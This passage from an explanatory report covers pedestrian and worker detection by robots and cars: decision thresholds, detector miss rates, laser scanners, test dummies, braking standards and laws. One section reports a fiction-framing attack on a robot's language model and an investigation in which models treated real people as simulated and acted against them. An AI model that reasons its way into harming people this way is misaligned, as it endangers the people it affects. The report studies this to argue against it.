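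Sermanet and colleagues have a procedure that could help find gaps in such wording. A model invents a situation in which a rule gives a bad result, proposes an amendment, and repeats this until it finds no more problems. For one generated constitution, amendments of this kind raised agreement with human judges from 68.7% to 80.6%. In their example, Asimov's First Law prevents a robot surgeon from operating because it may not "injure" anyone, so the amended law allows harm that prevents greater harm. The same procedure could test the term "human being" by asking for situations in which a robot follows the rule exactly and still hurts someone whom it didn't count as human. A person should review the results, because after ten rounds the amended rules tend to become long and general, and each added exception creates another case in which the rule doesn't apply.

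Researchers could test this with FairYield's scenes by comparing no rule, a rule that uses the word "human", and a rule with the three lines above. If the yield rate for "paralysed" stayed near 10% under all three, the wording would not be the problem.

### Real people and simulated ones

A model may recognize a human figure and still conclude that no one can get hurt, because the figure belongs to a game, a film or a test. Sermanet and colleagues describe an attack that uses this, in which someone persuades a robot's model that a dangerous request is fiction. They counter it by adding a reminder to the prompt that the model is in the real world "with real people" and not in a simulation, a play or a dream. They report that the reminder can help but don't guarantee that it will. With one of their amended constitutions, the model rejected all the attacks in their test even without the reminder.

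A model can also reason its way to believing that real people are simulated. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes an incident in the UK AI Security Institute's own tests. After that incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that a model often gave invalid reasons for treating real people as simulated, and then acted against them. Most of the other models examined also went ahead in situations where, if asked directly, they said that real people would be harmed.

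The belief that a person is simulated would rarely justify a harmful act even if it were probably true. The expected harm is:

expected harm = probability that the person is real × harm if they are real

Suppose a language model controlling a robot is 95% sure that it is in a simulation, and it is considering an action that would break a person's arm if the person is real. The action has a 5% chance of causing that injury, and its only benefit is finishing a task a little sooner. The model would have to be almost certain that it was in a simulation before it could ignore the risk, and it has no reliable way to become that certain from inside a test.

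The reminder used by Sermanet and colleagues, "You are not in a simulation", is false in the simulators where developers test robots, often with the same prompt. A model that can tell it is in a simulator then has a reason to distrust its instructions. A rule to treat every apparent person as real, whether or not the scene is a simulation, requires the same behaviour without making a false statement. It also makes simulator tests more useful, because a model that follows the rule will behave in them as it would around a real person.

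## Rules that act before a person is recognised

A machine should stop once the probability that a person is in its way reaches a threshold, which depends on how much harm a needless stop does and how much worse it is to hit someone. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general formula for calculating such a threshold from how bad each error is.

### How likely a person has to be

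Let p be the probability that a person is present, F the cost of a false alarm and L the cost of missing a person. If correct decisions cost nothing, stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it is a mistake only when nobody is there. Driving on has an expected cost of p × L. Stopping is therefore better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

p > F ÷ (F + L)

If missing a person is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the machine should stop whenever the probability that an object is a person exceeds 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%. It should therefore stop even if it assigns a 99.8% probability to the object being a lamppost and 0.2% to it being a person. Elkan gives a milder example from banking, where it can make sense to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

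Stopping for a real person also takes some time, but this hardly changes the threshold. If every stop causes a loss of F, the threshold becomes F ÷ L, which is exactly 0.001 here. Late braking has a larger effect because it may not prevent all the harm. If it would prevent only a tenth of the harm, the threshold rises to 0.01.

A threshold of 0.001 allows up to 1,000 false alarms for each person protected. Suppose a car checks its path ten times a second, and a person is in the path in one check out of 10,000. In 28 hours of driving, the car makes about a million checks, 100 of them with a person in the path. With a very low threshold, it might react correctly in 99 of those 100 checks, but also react falsely in 1% of the others, or 9,999 checks. Only about one reaction in a hundred would be to a real person. Even if the false reactions came in runs of ten, the car would brake unnecessarily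 every 100 seconds on average.

By the formula, reacting is still worthwhile. The false alarms add up to 9,999 F, while reacting to a person 99 times avoids 99,000 F. But the calculation assumes that each false alarm is equally bad however many there are. A driver whose car brakes for no reason every couple of minutes will probably switch off the system, which then protects nobody.

A detector's confidence score also can't simply stand in for p. Elkan proves how a probability should change when people are rarer on the road than in the training data. The formula is simplest in odds, where a probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1:

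odds on the road = odds from the detector × (odds of a person on the road ÷ odds of a person in the training data)

Suppose half of the training examples show a person, and the detector gives an object a score of 0.9. On a road where one check in 10,000 involves a person, the probability that the object is a person is only 0.0009, just under the threshold for stopping. Outside a school, where one check in 100 might involve a person, the same score means a probability of about 0.08, and the car should clearly stop. A developer could therefore use a lower score threshold near schools.

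This calculation works only if people look the same in both places and the original scores were accurate probabilities. Elkan writes that one older kind of classifier usually ranks examples correctly but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and recommends finding the right cut-off by experiment. This advice also suits detectors, because their scores often can't be read as exact probabilities.

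### What needless braking costs

Needless braking can injure people too. AP's *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason* describes an investigation of nearly 3 million cars whose automatic brakes may engage when nothing is ahead. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, had received 1,294 complaints, 47 reports of crashes and 112 of injuries. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) covers another 295,125 Hondas, with 475 reports and three alleged crashes. Honda suggested that some drivers might not understand the system's limits. Many owners complained that dealers couldn't reproduce the braking or told them it was normal.

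By contrast, the US regulator closed its investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because the hazard was low and reports had fallen sharply, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The braking had not brought the cars close enough to the vehicles behind them to cause a collision. There were 300 reports when the investigation opened in 2022, but 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. Tesla had released software updates to address the problem in early 2022.

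These cases show that F can include injuries, and that F depends on how hard and how long the car brakes. They can't supply a value for F ÷ L, because most drivers probably don't report a brief false alarm and the figures don't include the people the same brakes saved.

A car can avoid some of this trade-off by responding in stages. If easing off the accelerator does harm equal to a ten-thousandth of L but would prevent a tenth of L, it is worth doing when p is above about 0.1%. If hard braking on a busy road does harm equal to a fiftieth of L, its threshold is about 2%. Uber's action suppression, which delayed emergency braking for a second to avoid false alarms, included no milder response.

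### What thresholds do to miss rates

Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran their detectors at four confidence thresholds, which shows how many people each threshold excludes. These are the miss rates for seven of the eight detectors on the same 194,909 pedestrians. "Fine-tuned" means the detector had extra training on street pictures of pedestrians.

| Detector | Threshold 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
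| Cascade R-CNN | 1.20% | 5.63% | 8.14% | 10.80% |
| F2DNet | 3.57% | 11.42% | 20.06% | 39.50% |
| YOLOv12-S, fine-tuned | 3.44% | 22.94% | 33.58% | 56.82% |
| YOLOv12-S | 5.92% | 19.79% | 31.26% | 61.96% |
| ALFNet | 7.17% | 34.11% | 43.94% | 60.62% |
| CSP | 12.61% | 25.14% | 35.77% | 52.23% |
| MGAN | 15.08% | 41.87% | 44.36% | 46.98% |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 increases the number of people Cascade R-CNN misses from about 2,300 to 21,000, and the number ALFNet misses from about 14,000 to 118,000. The detector had produced a correct box for each of these additional people, but the software then discarded it.

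The same threshold affects detectors differently. MGAN's miss rate rises by 27 points as the threshold rises from 0 to 0.25 but by 5 points after that, so it gives most people either a high score or a very low one. YOLOv12-S gives many people scores in the middle, and its miss rate rises by 42 points between 0.25 and 0.75. An engineer who switches detectors but keeps the old threshold may unknowingly change how many people the rule protects.

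The choice of detector can matter more than the threshold. Cascade R-CNN misses fewer people at a threshold of 0.75 than MGAN or CSP does at 0, where the software keeps every box. Khoshkdahan and colleagues don't report false positives at each threshold, so their results can't establish which setting is best for a car. Raising the threshold can also increase misses more for some people than for others. For CSP, the gap between people seen from the side and people seen from behind grew from 5.8 points at a threshold of 0 to 13.6 at 0.75.

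### Machines that stop for any object

Many machines don't need to recognise anyone, because they stop for any object in the wrong place.

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | Light beams between two posts | A stop signal when something blocks a beam | A person crawling under the lowest beam |
| Laser scanner | Distances to the nearest surfaces in one flat plane | A signal to slow down or stop when something enters a zone | Anyone entirely above or below the plane |
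| Motion detection | A series of camera pictures | An alert when something moves | A person who keeps still |
| Occupancy grid | Distances from several 3D sensors | A map of occupied, empty and unknown space | Surfaces that reflect too little light; objects the machine must touch |
| Obstacle avoidance in a car | Lidar points and other sensor data | A path around obstacles, or a stop | A person who has not yet stepped into the path |

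A **laser scanner** usually has two zones. Pilz's *Safety laser scanner PSENscan* describes one that slows the machine when something enters the outer "warning zone" and stops it when something enters the inner "protected field". A scanner on a vehicle should scan no higher than 20 centimetres above the floor, so that it detects people lying down. At that height, its beam also reaches the shins of someone walking and the wheels of a wheelchair, so the people whom camera detectors often miss get the same protection as everyone else.

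The size of the zone still depends on assumptions about people. The basic calculation is:

distance = walking speed × (time the machine takes to stop + response time of the scanner and controller) + safety supplements

The standard walking speed is 1.6 metres per second. If the machine needs 0.4 seconds to stop and the electronics need another 0.1 seconds, the zone must extend 0.8 metres plus the supplements. Someone running at 4 metres per second would travel 2 metres in that time. The edition of the standard used for this calculation (ISO, 2010) doesn't cover running, jumping or falling.

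In a manual from the German manufacturer SICK, the example calculations for scanners on moving vehicles include only the vehicle's speed, on the assumption that a person "recognizes the danger and stands still". A toddler may not recognise the danger, and a blind person may not know that the vehicle is there. The manual also lists a resolution of 70 millimetres, about the width of a leg, as sufficient for detecting people. A white cane is narrower than that, and a small child's ankle can be too.

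The main weakness of light curtains and of 3D cameras mounted above a robot is that they can miss a person close to the floor. DGUV's *Protective devices with 3D safety zones on machinery*, from the association of German accident insurers, explains that the European standard puts a light curtain's lowest beam 30 centimetres above the ground to stop people crawling beneath it unnoticed. The standard had no specific rule for 3D zones. Another DGUV document advises that a 3D zone should not reach the floor, because the system would treat the floor as an obstacle. It also warns of a remaining risk if the zone starts more than 20 centimetres up, because a person lying flat could be below it.

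These systems have false alarms too. DGUV's *Using laser scanners* (2015) warns that if a zone is too close to a wall or other surroundings, the scanner can detect them by accident and occasionally stop the machine. Goods that have to pass through a zone cause false alarms more regularly, so Pilz's scanner has "muting" inputs that suspend the protection while material passes. This leaves a gap in the protection if a person walks in beside the goods.

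After a stop, the machine has to stay stopped until the danger is over. *Abschnitt 5.5* requires a transfer car, which moves goods between conveyors, to stop before it hits "the person or the obstacle", and allows a restart only after someone has found and removed the cause and confirmed this by hand. The same requirement would have kept the Cruise taxi in San Francisco from moving off again, though a taxi company would need enough remote staff to clear the many harmless stops.

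### Treating unidentified objects as human

A robot that works with other objects can't stop for all of them. Vu, Denenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamically Determining Workspace Safe Zones with Speed and Separation Monitoring*, a patent application from the company Veo Robotics, describe a system that treats everything as human unless it has good evidence to the contrary:

1. Several 3D sensors measure the distance to the nearest surface in each direction.
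2. The software divides the workspace into cubes about 5 centimetres wide. It marks the cubes between a sensor and a surface as empty, those at the surface as occupied and those behind it as unknown.
3. It combines the data from all sensors. Any cube that no sensor has confirmed as empty stays unknown.
4. It treats unknown space as if a person were in it, and slows or stops the robot if that space is too close.

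In one version, the robot's maximum speed is proportional to the square root of its distance from the nearest possible person, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A robot four times as far away can move twice as fast.

A known danger with sensors that work by reflection is that dark or slanted surfaces may return no signal, which looks the same as empty space. Vu and colleagues therefore mark a cube of space as empty only if the sensor detects something beyond it, and they tilt the sensors down so that most rays reach the floor. Someone in dark clothing should then leave a patch of unknown space, which stops the robot as a visible person would.

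Treating all unknown space as occupied can stop the robot too often, because every person and moving arm blocks part of the view. The software can instead treat hidden space as occupied only if a person could have reached it. It expands this area from entrances and occupied spaces at roughly the speed people move, and clears any part that a sensor confirms is empty. If the speed is set to 1.6 metres per second, a hidden corner three metres from a door would be treated as occupied after about two seconds, but someone running could reach it sooner.

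The robot also has to touch its workpieces, the objects it works on. Vu and colleagues propose giving the software a model of each workpiece and treating anything that doesn't match as human. The software could also accept an object as a workpiece only if it arrives at a particular place, such as the top of a conveyor belt. A person sitting on the belt would then be treated as a workpiece and lose protection, so the factory has to forbid sitting there. If the software loses track of which object is the workpiece, the robot stops until a worker confirms that the area is safe.

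Another option is to run several classifiers and treat an object as human if any of them classifies it as one. Vu and colleagues explain that such a system "identifies things that are definitely not humans". Suppose three classifiers each miss 5% of people and mistake 5% of workpieces for people. If their errors are independent, all three will miss a given person 0.0125% of the time, but at least one will mistake a given workpiece for a person 14% of the time. In a factory, mistaking a workpiece for a person mostly causes delays.

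Veo turned the approach into a product called FreeMove. Intel, which supplied chips for it, describes a system that tracks the robot, workpieces, people and hidden areas, and signals the robot when a human gets closer than a "protective separation distance". Robotics 24/7's *Veo Robotics Obtains ISO Safety Certification for FreeMove* reports that the German testing company TÜV Rheinland certified FreeMove. An earlier system from the US standards institute NIST had no "human" class. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes laser scanners that measured the position and speed of "humans (or any moving objects)", and software that calculated how far the robot had to stay away from them.

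### What a class still adds

A system that can tell people from machines needs to stop less often. *Person and Object Detection*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a robot that slows down or stops when a person approaches but keeps working when a machine does. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) tested this idea at the same institute in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*. Three ceiling cameras monitored a robot arm, and a detector had to distinguish people from the driverless vehicles that carry goods around the hall.

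The detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 people, about 25%. The test pictures deliberately included hard cases, such as someone tying a shoe, carrying a large box or covered completely, so this isn't the rate for an ordinary working day. But the robot would have kept moving near anyone the detector missed or mistook for a vehicle, whereas a label-free system would have stopped.

Kurzidem and colleagues calculated that combining nine frames would be enough to meet a safety target of fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour, if errors in different frames were independent. The chance of missing someone in nine frames in a row would be 0.2518⁹, or about 0.000004. But the target covers a whole hour. At ten frames a second, a person who stayed in the area for an hour would appear in 4,000 groups of nine frames, and the expected number of complete misses would be about 0.016. If each of these counted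 as a dangerous failure, the system would need to combine 15 frames to meet the target. A worker can walk 2.4 metres in those 1.5 seconds, so the safety zone would have to be larger.

Kurzidem and colleagues acknowledge that errors in neighbouring frames also aren't independent when someone stays bent over a shoe. As a fallback, they added motion detection without AI, which can detect a person in an unusual pose as soon as they move. It can't distinguish a person from a vehicle, so the robot could ignore movement only where the AI detector has identified a vehicle. Both methods could miss someone who has collapsed and lies still, so detecting that person would require a laser scanner or an occupancy grid.

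On the road, classifying objects helps most with people who are standing still. Software can predict a moving object's path from its speed alone, and in Tempe that might well have worked better than Uber's wrong labels. But a person standing at the kerb, unlike a post, may step out. Someone two metres from the car's path who sets off at 1.5 metres per second reaches it in 1.3 seconds. In that time, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers more than 18 metres, compared with a braking distance of about 14 metres at 7 m/s². A car that slows down only once its path is blocked may therefore be too late, but it can't slow down for every post.

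Classifying objects also lets the car leave 1.5 metres for a cyclist and pass a bollard more closely. If it left 1.5 metres for every object, a car 1.8 metres wide would need a gap of 4.8 metres to pass between two of them, and couldn't get through many city streets with parked cars.

Sometimes a car can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles. Suppose the one on the left has a 30% chance of being a person and the one on the right a 2% chance. With a threshold of 0.1%, the software treats both as people and has no basis for choosing a side. If it keeps the probabilities, it can steer right, where the expected harm is fifteen times lower at the same speed. The threshold should therefore determine when the car starts to protect someone, but the software should keep the probabilities for later decisions.

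### Improving the detector

Training a detector on more examples of the people it misses can have mixed results. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues did this with YOLOv12-S, the gap between people with legs together and legs apart fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points at a threshold of 0.75, and the overall miss rate fell from 62% to 57%. But the gap between people seen from the side and from behind grew from 7.7 to 11.5 points. At thresholds of 0.25 and 0.5, the extra training slightly raised the overall miss rate. A developer who tested only one threshold or one group could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

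Kurzidem and colleagues recommend repeatedly finding a situation in which the detector fails, recording more examples of it, and testing again. This uses a limited budget better than collecting ordinary street scenes, most of which contain people the detector already finds. However, someone still has to think of the situation, such as a worker in a fire protection suit, before an accident reveals it.

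**Synthetic pictures** can supply examples of rare cases, but a detector may learn the quirks of the software that made them. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026), a paper on recognising faked faces, cites several studies in which training on synthetic faces alone gave lower accuracy on real ones. It also warns that improvements in fairness may not carry over to real footage. In X-World, training on simulated wheelchair users likewise helped on real streets only when combined with real photographs.

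Reweighting makes errors on some examples count more during training. Elkan shows that, for a classifier that acts at a probability of 0.5, giving examples without a person a thousandth of their normal weight has the same effect in theory as lowering the threshold to 0.001. For the two kinds of classifier examined, Elkan recommends changing the threshold instead, because reweighting had little effect on what they learned. Neither was a neural network, so this is weak evidence about modern detectors. But changing the threshold is also much easier, since it requires no retraining.

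Giving more weight to one group of people is a different use of the method. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found in simulations that it can shift errors onto smaller groups in which the condition to be predicted is more common. The simulations used abstract groups and no pictures, so they don't predict what would happen to pedestrians, but they do support checking every group's error rate afterwards, rather than only the gap between two groups. A developer who gives children more weight should also check the error rates for wheelchair users and people lying down.

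Separate scores for each group don't improve a detector, but they show whether another remedy has worked. Kurzidem and colleagues warn that average precision can hide systematic errors, and prefer counts of missed people and false alarms. The counts must be large enough to mean something. If a detector finds all 300 wheelchair users in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%:

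highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of people tested, when the detector misses none

Other sensors can help in cases where adding more pictures doesn't. A thermal camera registers body heat, so it works in darkness and doesn't depend on the colour of someone's skin or clothes. But its picture loses contrast when the road is as warm as the person, and a fire protection suit can hide much of the wearer's heat. Lidar would still detect the shape of the suit, unless the material reflects too little light. A system with both sensors protects the most people if either one can trigger the rule. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms, but the system then misses everyone whom either sensor misses.

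## Test dummies, standards and laws

To sell a car, a carmaker has to pass track tests in which a platform moves a dummy into the car's path and instruments record whether the car brakes in time. The carmaker doesn't have to publish how often its system fails to detect people. In practice, the people protected are those who resemble the dummy closely enough, at the speeds and in the light listed in the test protocol.

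The US regulation on test equipment, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, defines the adult mannequin as a device with the "appearance and radar cross section that simulates an adult pedestrian". Many different adults would fit that definition. The mannequin follows an international standard, ISO 19206-2, and is 1.80 metres tall, with black hair, a long-sleeved black shirt and blue trousers. The child mannequin is 1.15 metres tall. The adult mannequin is taller than nearly all women, and someone 1.60 metres tall has to be 11% closer to a camera to appear the same height in the picture.

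### The American braking standard

These are the pedestrian tests in Standard No. 127, the US rule on automatic emergency braking. In each one, the car must stop or slow without touching the dummy.

| Dummy | Movement | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Walks across from the right at 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day and night |
| Adult | Runs across from the left at 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day |
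| Child | Runs out from behind parked cars at 5 km/h | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Adult | Stands in the car's path | 10–55 km/h | Day and night |
| Adult | Walks ahead of the car in the same direction at 5 km/h | 10–65 km/h | Day and night |

The night tests use both low and high beams, according to *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, a page by the test equipment maker 4activeSystems. They matter because 77% of American pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, as NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) reports. But the tests use the child dummy only in daylight, so a car could pass all of them without having to detect a child at night.

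On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying its automatic emergency braking mandate by two years, from September 2029 to September 2031 for large carmakers and from 2030 to 2032 for small manufacturers. The change is not final, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes it sound that way. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal's official publication, and the current deadlines apply until NHTSA adopts a final rule.

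NHTSA justifies the delay by saying that cars from the 2025 model year have trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. In 2024, it considered the technology mature enough to require, partly because many 2019 and 2020 models had repeatedly avoided the mannequin. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American safety group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. Carmakers reasonably object that a system tuned to pass difficult night tests may also brake unnecessarily. But this objection concerns the hardest tests, and NHTSA could postpone those while keeping the 2029 deadline for the daylight ones.

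In November 2024, NHTSA corrected an error in the rule's hidden-pedestrian test, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, then asked a federal court to review the whole rule. A bill in Congress, the House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Magnus White and Safe Streets for Everyone Act of 2026* (2026), would require the government to start amending the rule within 180 days so that braking for vulnerable road users works in daylight and low light.

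Nearly all new American vehicles up to 4.5 tonnes have some form of automatic braking because 20 carmakers have met a voluntary pledge, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. The pledge only required cars to slow down in certain tests with a vehicle ahead, so it doesn't guarantee that a car will brake for a pedestrian, let alone an unusual one.

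### Euro NCAP and the UN regulation

Euro NCAP, a European programme that gives new cars star ratings, can't keep a car off the market, but carmakers compete for its stars. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) uses an adult dummy and a child dummy that meet the same ISO standard as the American ones. The adult walks or runs across the road, walks ahead of the car, or crosses as the car turns. The child runs out from behind parked cars by day and at night. Tests with the child dummy account for a quarter of the pedestrian points. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions* (2026) lists the same two pedestrian dummies.

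Since January 2026, Euro NCAP has also offered carmakers points for "robustness layers", which are variations on the basic tests. One layer, "appearance", uses the same kind of road user with a different colour, shape or accessories. Another, "type", uses a different kind of road user, such as a lorry instead of a car or a standing scooter instead of a bicycle. The protocol gives no example for pedestrians. A wheelchair user would presumably count, but so might someone who is much easier to detect.

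For both of these variations, the carmaker submits evidence from real driving, and the laboratory runs no tests. Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) calls for at least three video clips, each three to five seconds long, in which the system classifies the road user. It also has spaces for detection rates and false alarms, but carmakers can leave them blank if the figures are commercially sensitive. A carmaker can choose its three best clips, so they show that the system sometimes works for the people in them, but not how often it misses people.

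Few points depend on this evidence. Euro NCAP divides the robustness points for each scenario equally among the variations that apply to it. For "appearance", the five pedestrian scenarios add up to:

0.25 ÷ 7 + 0.25 ÷ 9 + 0.125 ÷ 10 + 0.125 ÷ 10 + 0.25 ÷ 10 ≈ 0.11 points

That is about 1% of the 10 points available for pedestrians. "Type" is worth the same.

Euro NCAP's method of choosing tests partly explains why rare groups are missing. *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios* (Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that previous updates added scenarios based on how often crashes happened and how severe they were. In the paper's German and Swedish data, crashes in which a car going straight hits someone crossing its path caused between 63% and 82% of pedestrian deaths, depending on the dataset, so it is sensible for a programme with few test runs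 to cover them first. But a group that makes up 1% of pedestrians will never rank high on such a list, even if each of its members is at much greater risk. The paper also cites tests in which braking systems did worse when clothing and lighting varied. The next update of the protocol is due in 2029.

*Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* (2026) covers Euro NCAP's work on equal protection for people inside the car. The pedestrian tests could benefit from similar attention.

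UN Regulation No. 152 sets the legal minimum for automatic braking in the EU, Japan and many other countries. Since July 2026, every new car sold in the EU has needed automatic braking for pedestrians. The UN test has one basic pedestrian scenario, in which a dummy crosses at 5 km/h in daylight while the car approaches at up to 60 km/h. At higher approach speeds, the car can pass even if it hits the dummy, as long as it has slowed down enough. The regulation allows braking to work less well in other conditions, but forbids the system to switch itself off or change its strategy unreasonably in them. This gives some protection at night, but the regulation sets no numerical requirement for night braking that a tester could check.

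| | US standard | Euro NCAP | UN Regulation No. 152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian dummy in the dark | Adult only | Adult and child | No |
| Wheelchair user | No | Not named | No |
| Person lying on the ground | No | Not named | No |
| Different clothing | No | Carmaker's clips only | No |
| Different skin tones | No | Not named | No |

A car may still brake for all these people. The tests simply don't require anyone to find out.

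### The reflective jacket

In January 2025, IIHS published a test of whether cars that brake for a standard dummy also brake for one in other clothes. Carrier Management reports that IIHS normally dresses its dummies in black shirts and blue trousers, much like those in the American regulation. The test used three 2023 models. Under the older IIHS ratings for braking at night, the Subaru Forester had the top grade, "superior", the Honda CR-V had "advanced", and the Mazda CX-5 had no rating.

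An adult dummy crossed the road in front of each car at right angles. It wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, or reflective strips arranged like those on road workers' clothing. The cars drove at 40 km/h, and the crossing was unlit, lit at half the level the US government recommends, or lit at the full level. *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* (Zino, 2025) reports that, overall, the CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the CX-5 in 88%, while the Forester hit it once.

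Clothing that makes people easier for drivers to see made no difference or did harm. The CR-V and CX-5 hit the dummy with reflective strips every time, at all three light levels, without slowing down. The CR-V also hit the dummy in the reflective jacket every time, according to Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows That Two Auto Braking Systems Can't See People* (2025). The Forester's only collision was also with a dummy in reflective clothing.

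Clothing doesn't explain all of this. If IIHS made the same number of runs with each outfit, the CR-V must have hit the dummy in about 68% of the runs with plain black or white clothes:

(84% − ½ × 100%) ÷ ½ = 68%

So the CR-V also did poorly when the dummy wore ordinary clothes, despite its second-best grade, and the strips and jacket made it do worse. They may have broken up the outline of the body, or reflected so much light from the headlights that the camera recorded bright shapes without a person around them. The Forester's result shows that equipment already on sale in 2023 could solve the problem.

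Three cars are too few to show how common the failure is, and all three have probably been replaced by models with different software. But one car's failure is enough to show that a good result with a standard dummy doesn't always carry over to other clothing. The failure matters because the people most likely to wear reflective strips work on roads at night.

### Cylinders that stand for a leg

Factory safety standards represent people in a much cruder way, with cylinders, rods and weights.

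| Standard | Test object | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13855, on where to place light curtains and scanners | Rods up to 14 mm, up to 40 mm and up to 70 mm thick | Finger, hand, leg |
| ISO 3691-4, on driverless industrial trucks | Upright cylinder 70 mm thick and 400 mm tall | Leg of someone standing |
| ISO 3691-4 | Cylinder 200 mm thick and 600 mm long, lying across the truck's path | Person on the ground |
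| ISO 13856-1, on pressure-sensitive mats | Weights | People over 35 kg, or children over 20 kg |

The sizes have direct consequences for the distance between a machine and its safety device. If a light curtain can detect a rod of thickness *d*, up to 40 millimetres, the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 adds this to the safety distance:

extra distance = 8 × (*d* − 14 mm)

The extra distance is zero for a curtain that detects 14-millimetre rods. It is 128 millimetres for one that detects only rods of 30 millimetres or more, because fingers can pass between the beams before the hand interrupts one. The standard adds 850 millimetres if the curtain detects only rods thicker than 40 millimetres, because a whole arm can reach through.

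Anyone smaller than the test object may go undetected. A typical four-year-old weighs about 16 kilograms and is too light to trigger a mat that only just meets the standard. That rarely matters in a factory, but it would matter if someone used the same mat in a shop or a museum.

These crude objects are better than the car industry's lifelike dummies in two respects. The test for driverless trucks includes a person on the ground, which none of the three car tests does. The standard for laser scanners, IEC 61496-3, also requires tests with black, white and highly reflective objects, which covers the range of clothing that two of the IIHS cars failed with.

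A cylinder can stand in for a person when testing a scanner, because the scanner only has to stop for objects. It can't be used to test a camera system that stops only for people, since that system should ignore a cylinder. As factories adopt AI that distinguishes workers from vehicles, testers will need realistic human figures and will have to decide whom those figures represent.

### Laws on unequal protection

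Germany has the clearest rule against treating people differently. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry published twenty rules for automated driving. The ninth forbids distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. Germany wrote the idea into its Road Traffic Act in 2021. Under the act, if a self-driving car can't avoid endangering one human life or another, its software may not weigh them by personal characteristics. EU Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, contains a similar ban.

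These rules prohibit deliberate choices between people. Li and colleagues found that detectors missed 44% of children and 24% of adults on average, but such a detector could probably comply because it doesn't choose between them. The rules would apply more directly to a language model like the one that usually drove on when a pedestrian was "paralysed", but only in an unavoidable accident, and in most of those scenes the car only had to stop. The rules also shouldn't prevent a car from giving children extra room, because it does so well before an accident becomes unavoidable.

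The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a Statement of Safety Principles, which officials will use to decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely enough. The principles must aim to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain are safer because of them. Both aims can be met on average while one group is worse off. The crash figures for driverless taxis, for example, don't separate children from adults, so they can't show whether children are worse off.

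The Act would allow the Statement to fix this by requiring carmakers to show results for separate groups of road users. While preparing the Statement, the minister must consult organisations that represent road users and have due regard to equality under the Equality Act 2010. The Department for Transport gathered evidence on the principles between June and September 2025, and planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. The Act mentions disabled people mainly as passengers, although they also cross the road. Officials deciding on permits for automated taxis and buses must consider whether the service will help people learn how to design such services for older and disabled passengers.

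The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to regulating the data. Article 10 requires the training and test data of high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and to have statistical properties suited to the people the system will be used on. For a robot's person detector, that could reasonably mean including enough wheelchair users and children in the data.

But the Act largely exempts cars from these duties. Article 2 leaves cars to the EU's vehicle-approval laws, and the Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes new AI rules under those laws. As adopted, the Act does apply the duties directly to AI safety components in machinery that needs an outside assessment. These duties were due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as August 2028. The Act also sets no number for "sufficiently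 representative" data. A company could meet the requirement with data that mirror the population, in which wheelchair users might be 1% of the people, and still have far too few wheelchair users to measure a miss rate.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a detector misses wheelchair users 5 percentage points more often than people on foot. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

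people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true miss rates. The number 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, with a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't exist.

| True miss rates | People needed in each group | People needed in the rare group if the other group is very large |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 432 | 283 |
| 10% and 15% | 683 | 400 |
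| 20% and 25% | 1,091 | 589 |
| 40% and 45% | 1,531 | 777 |

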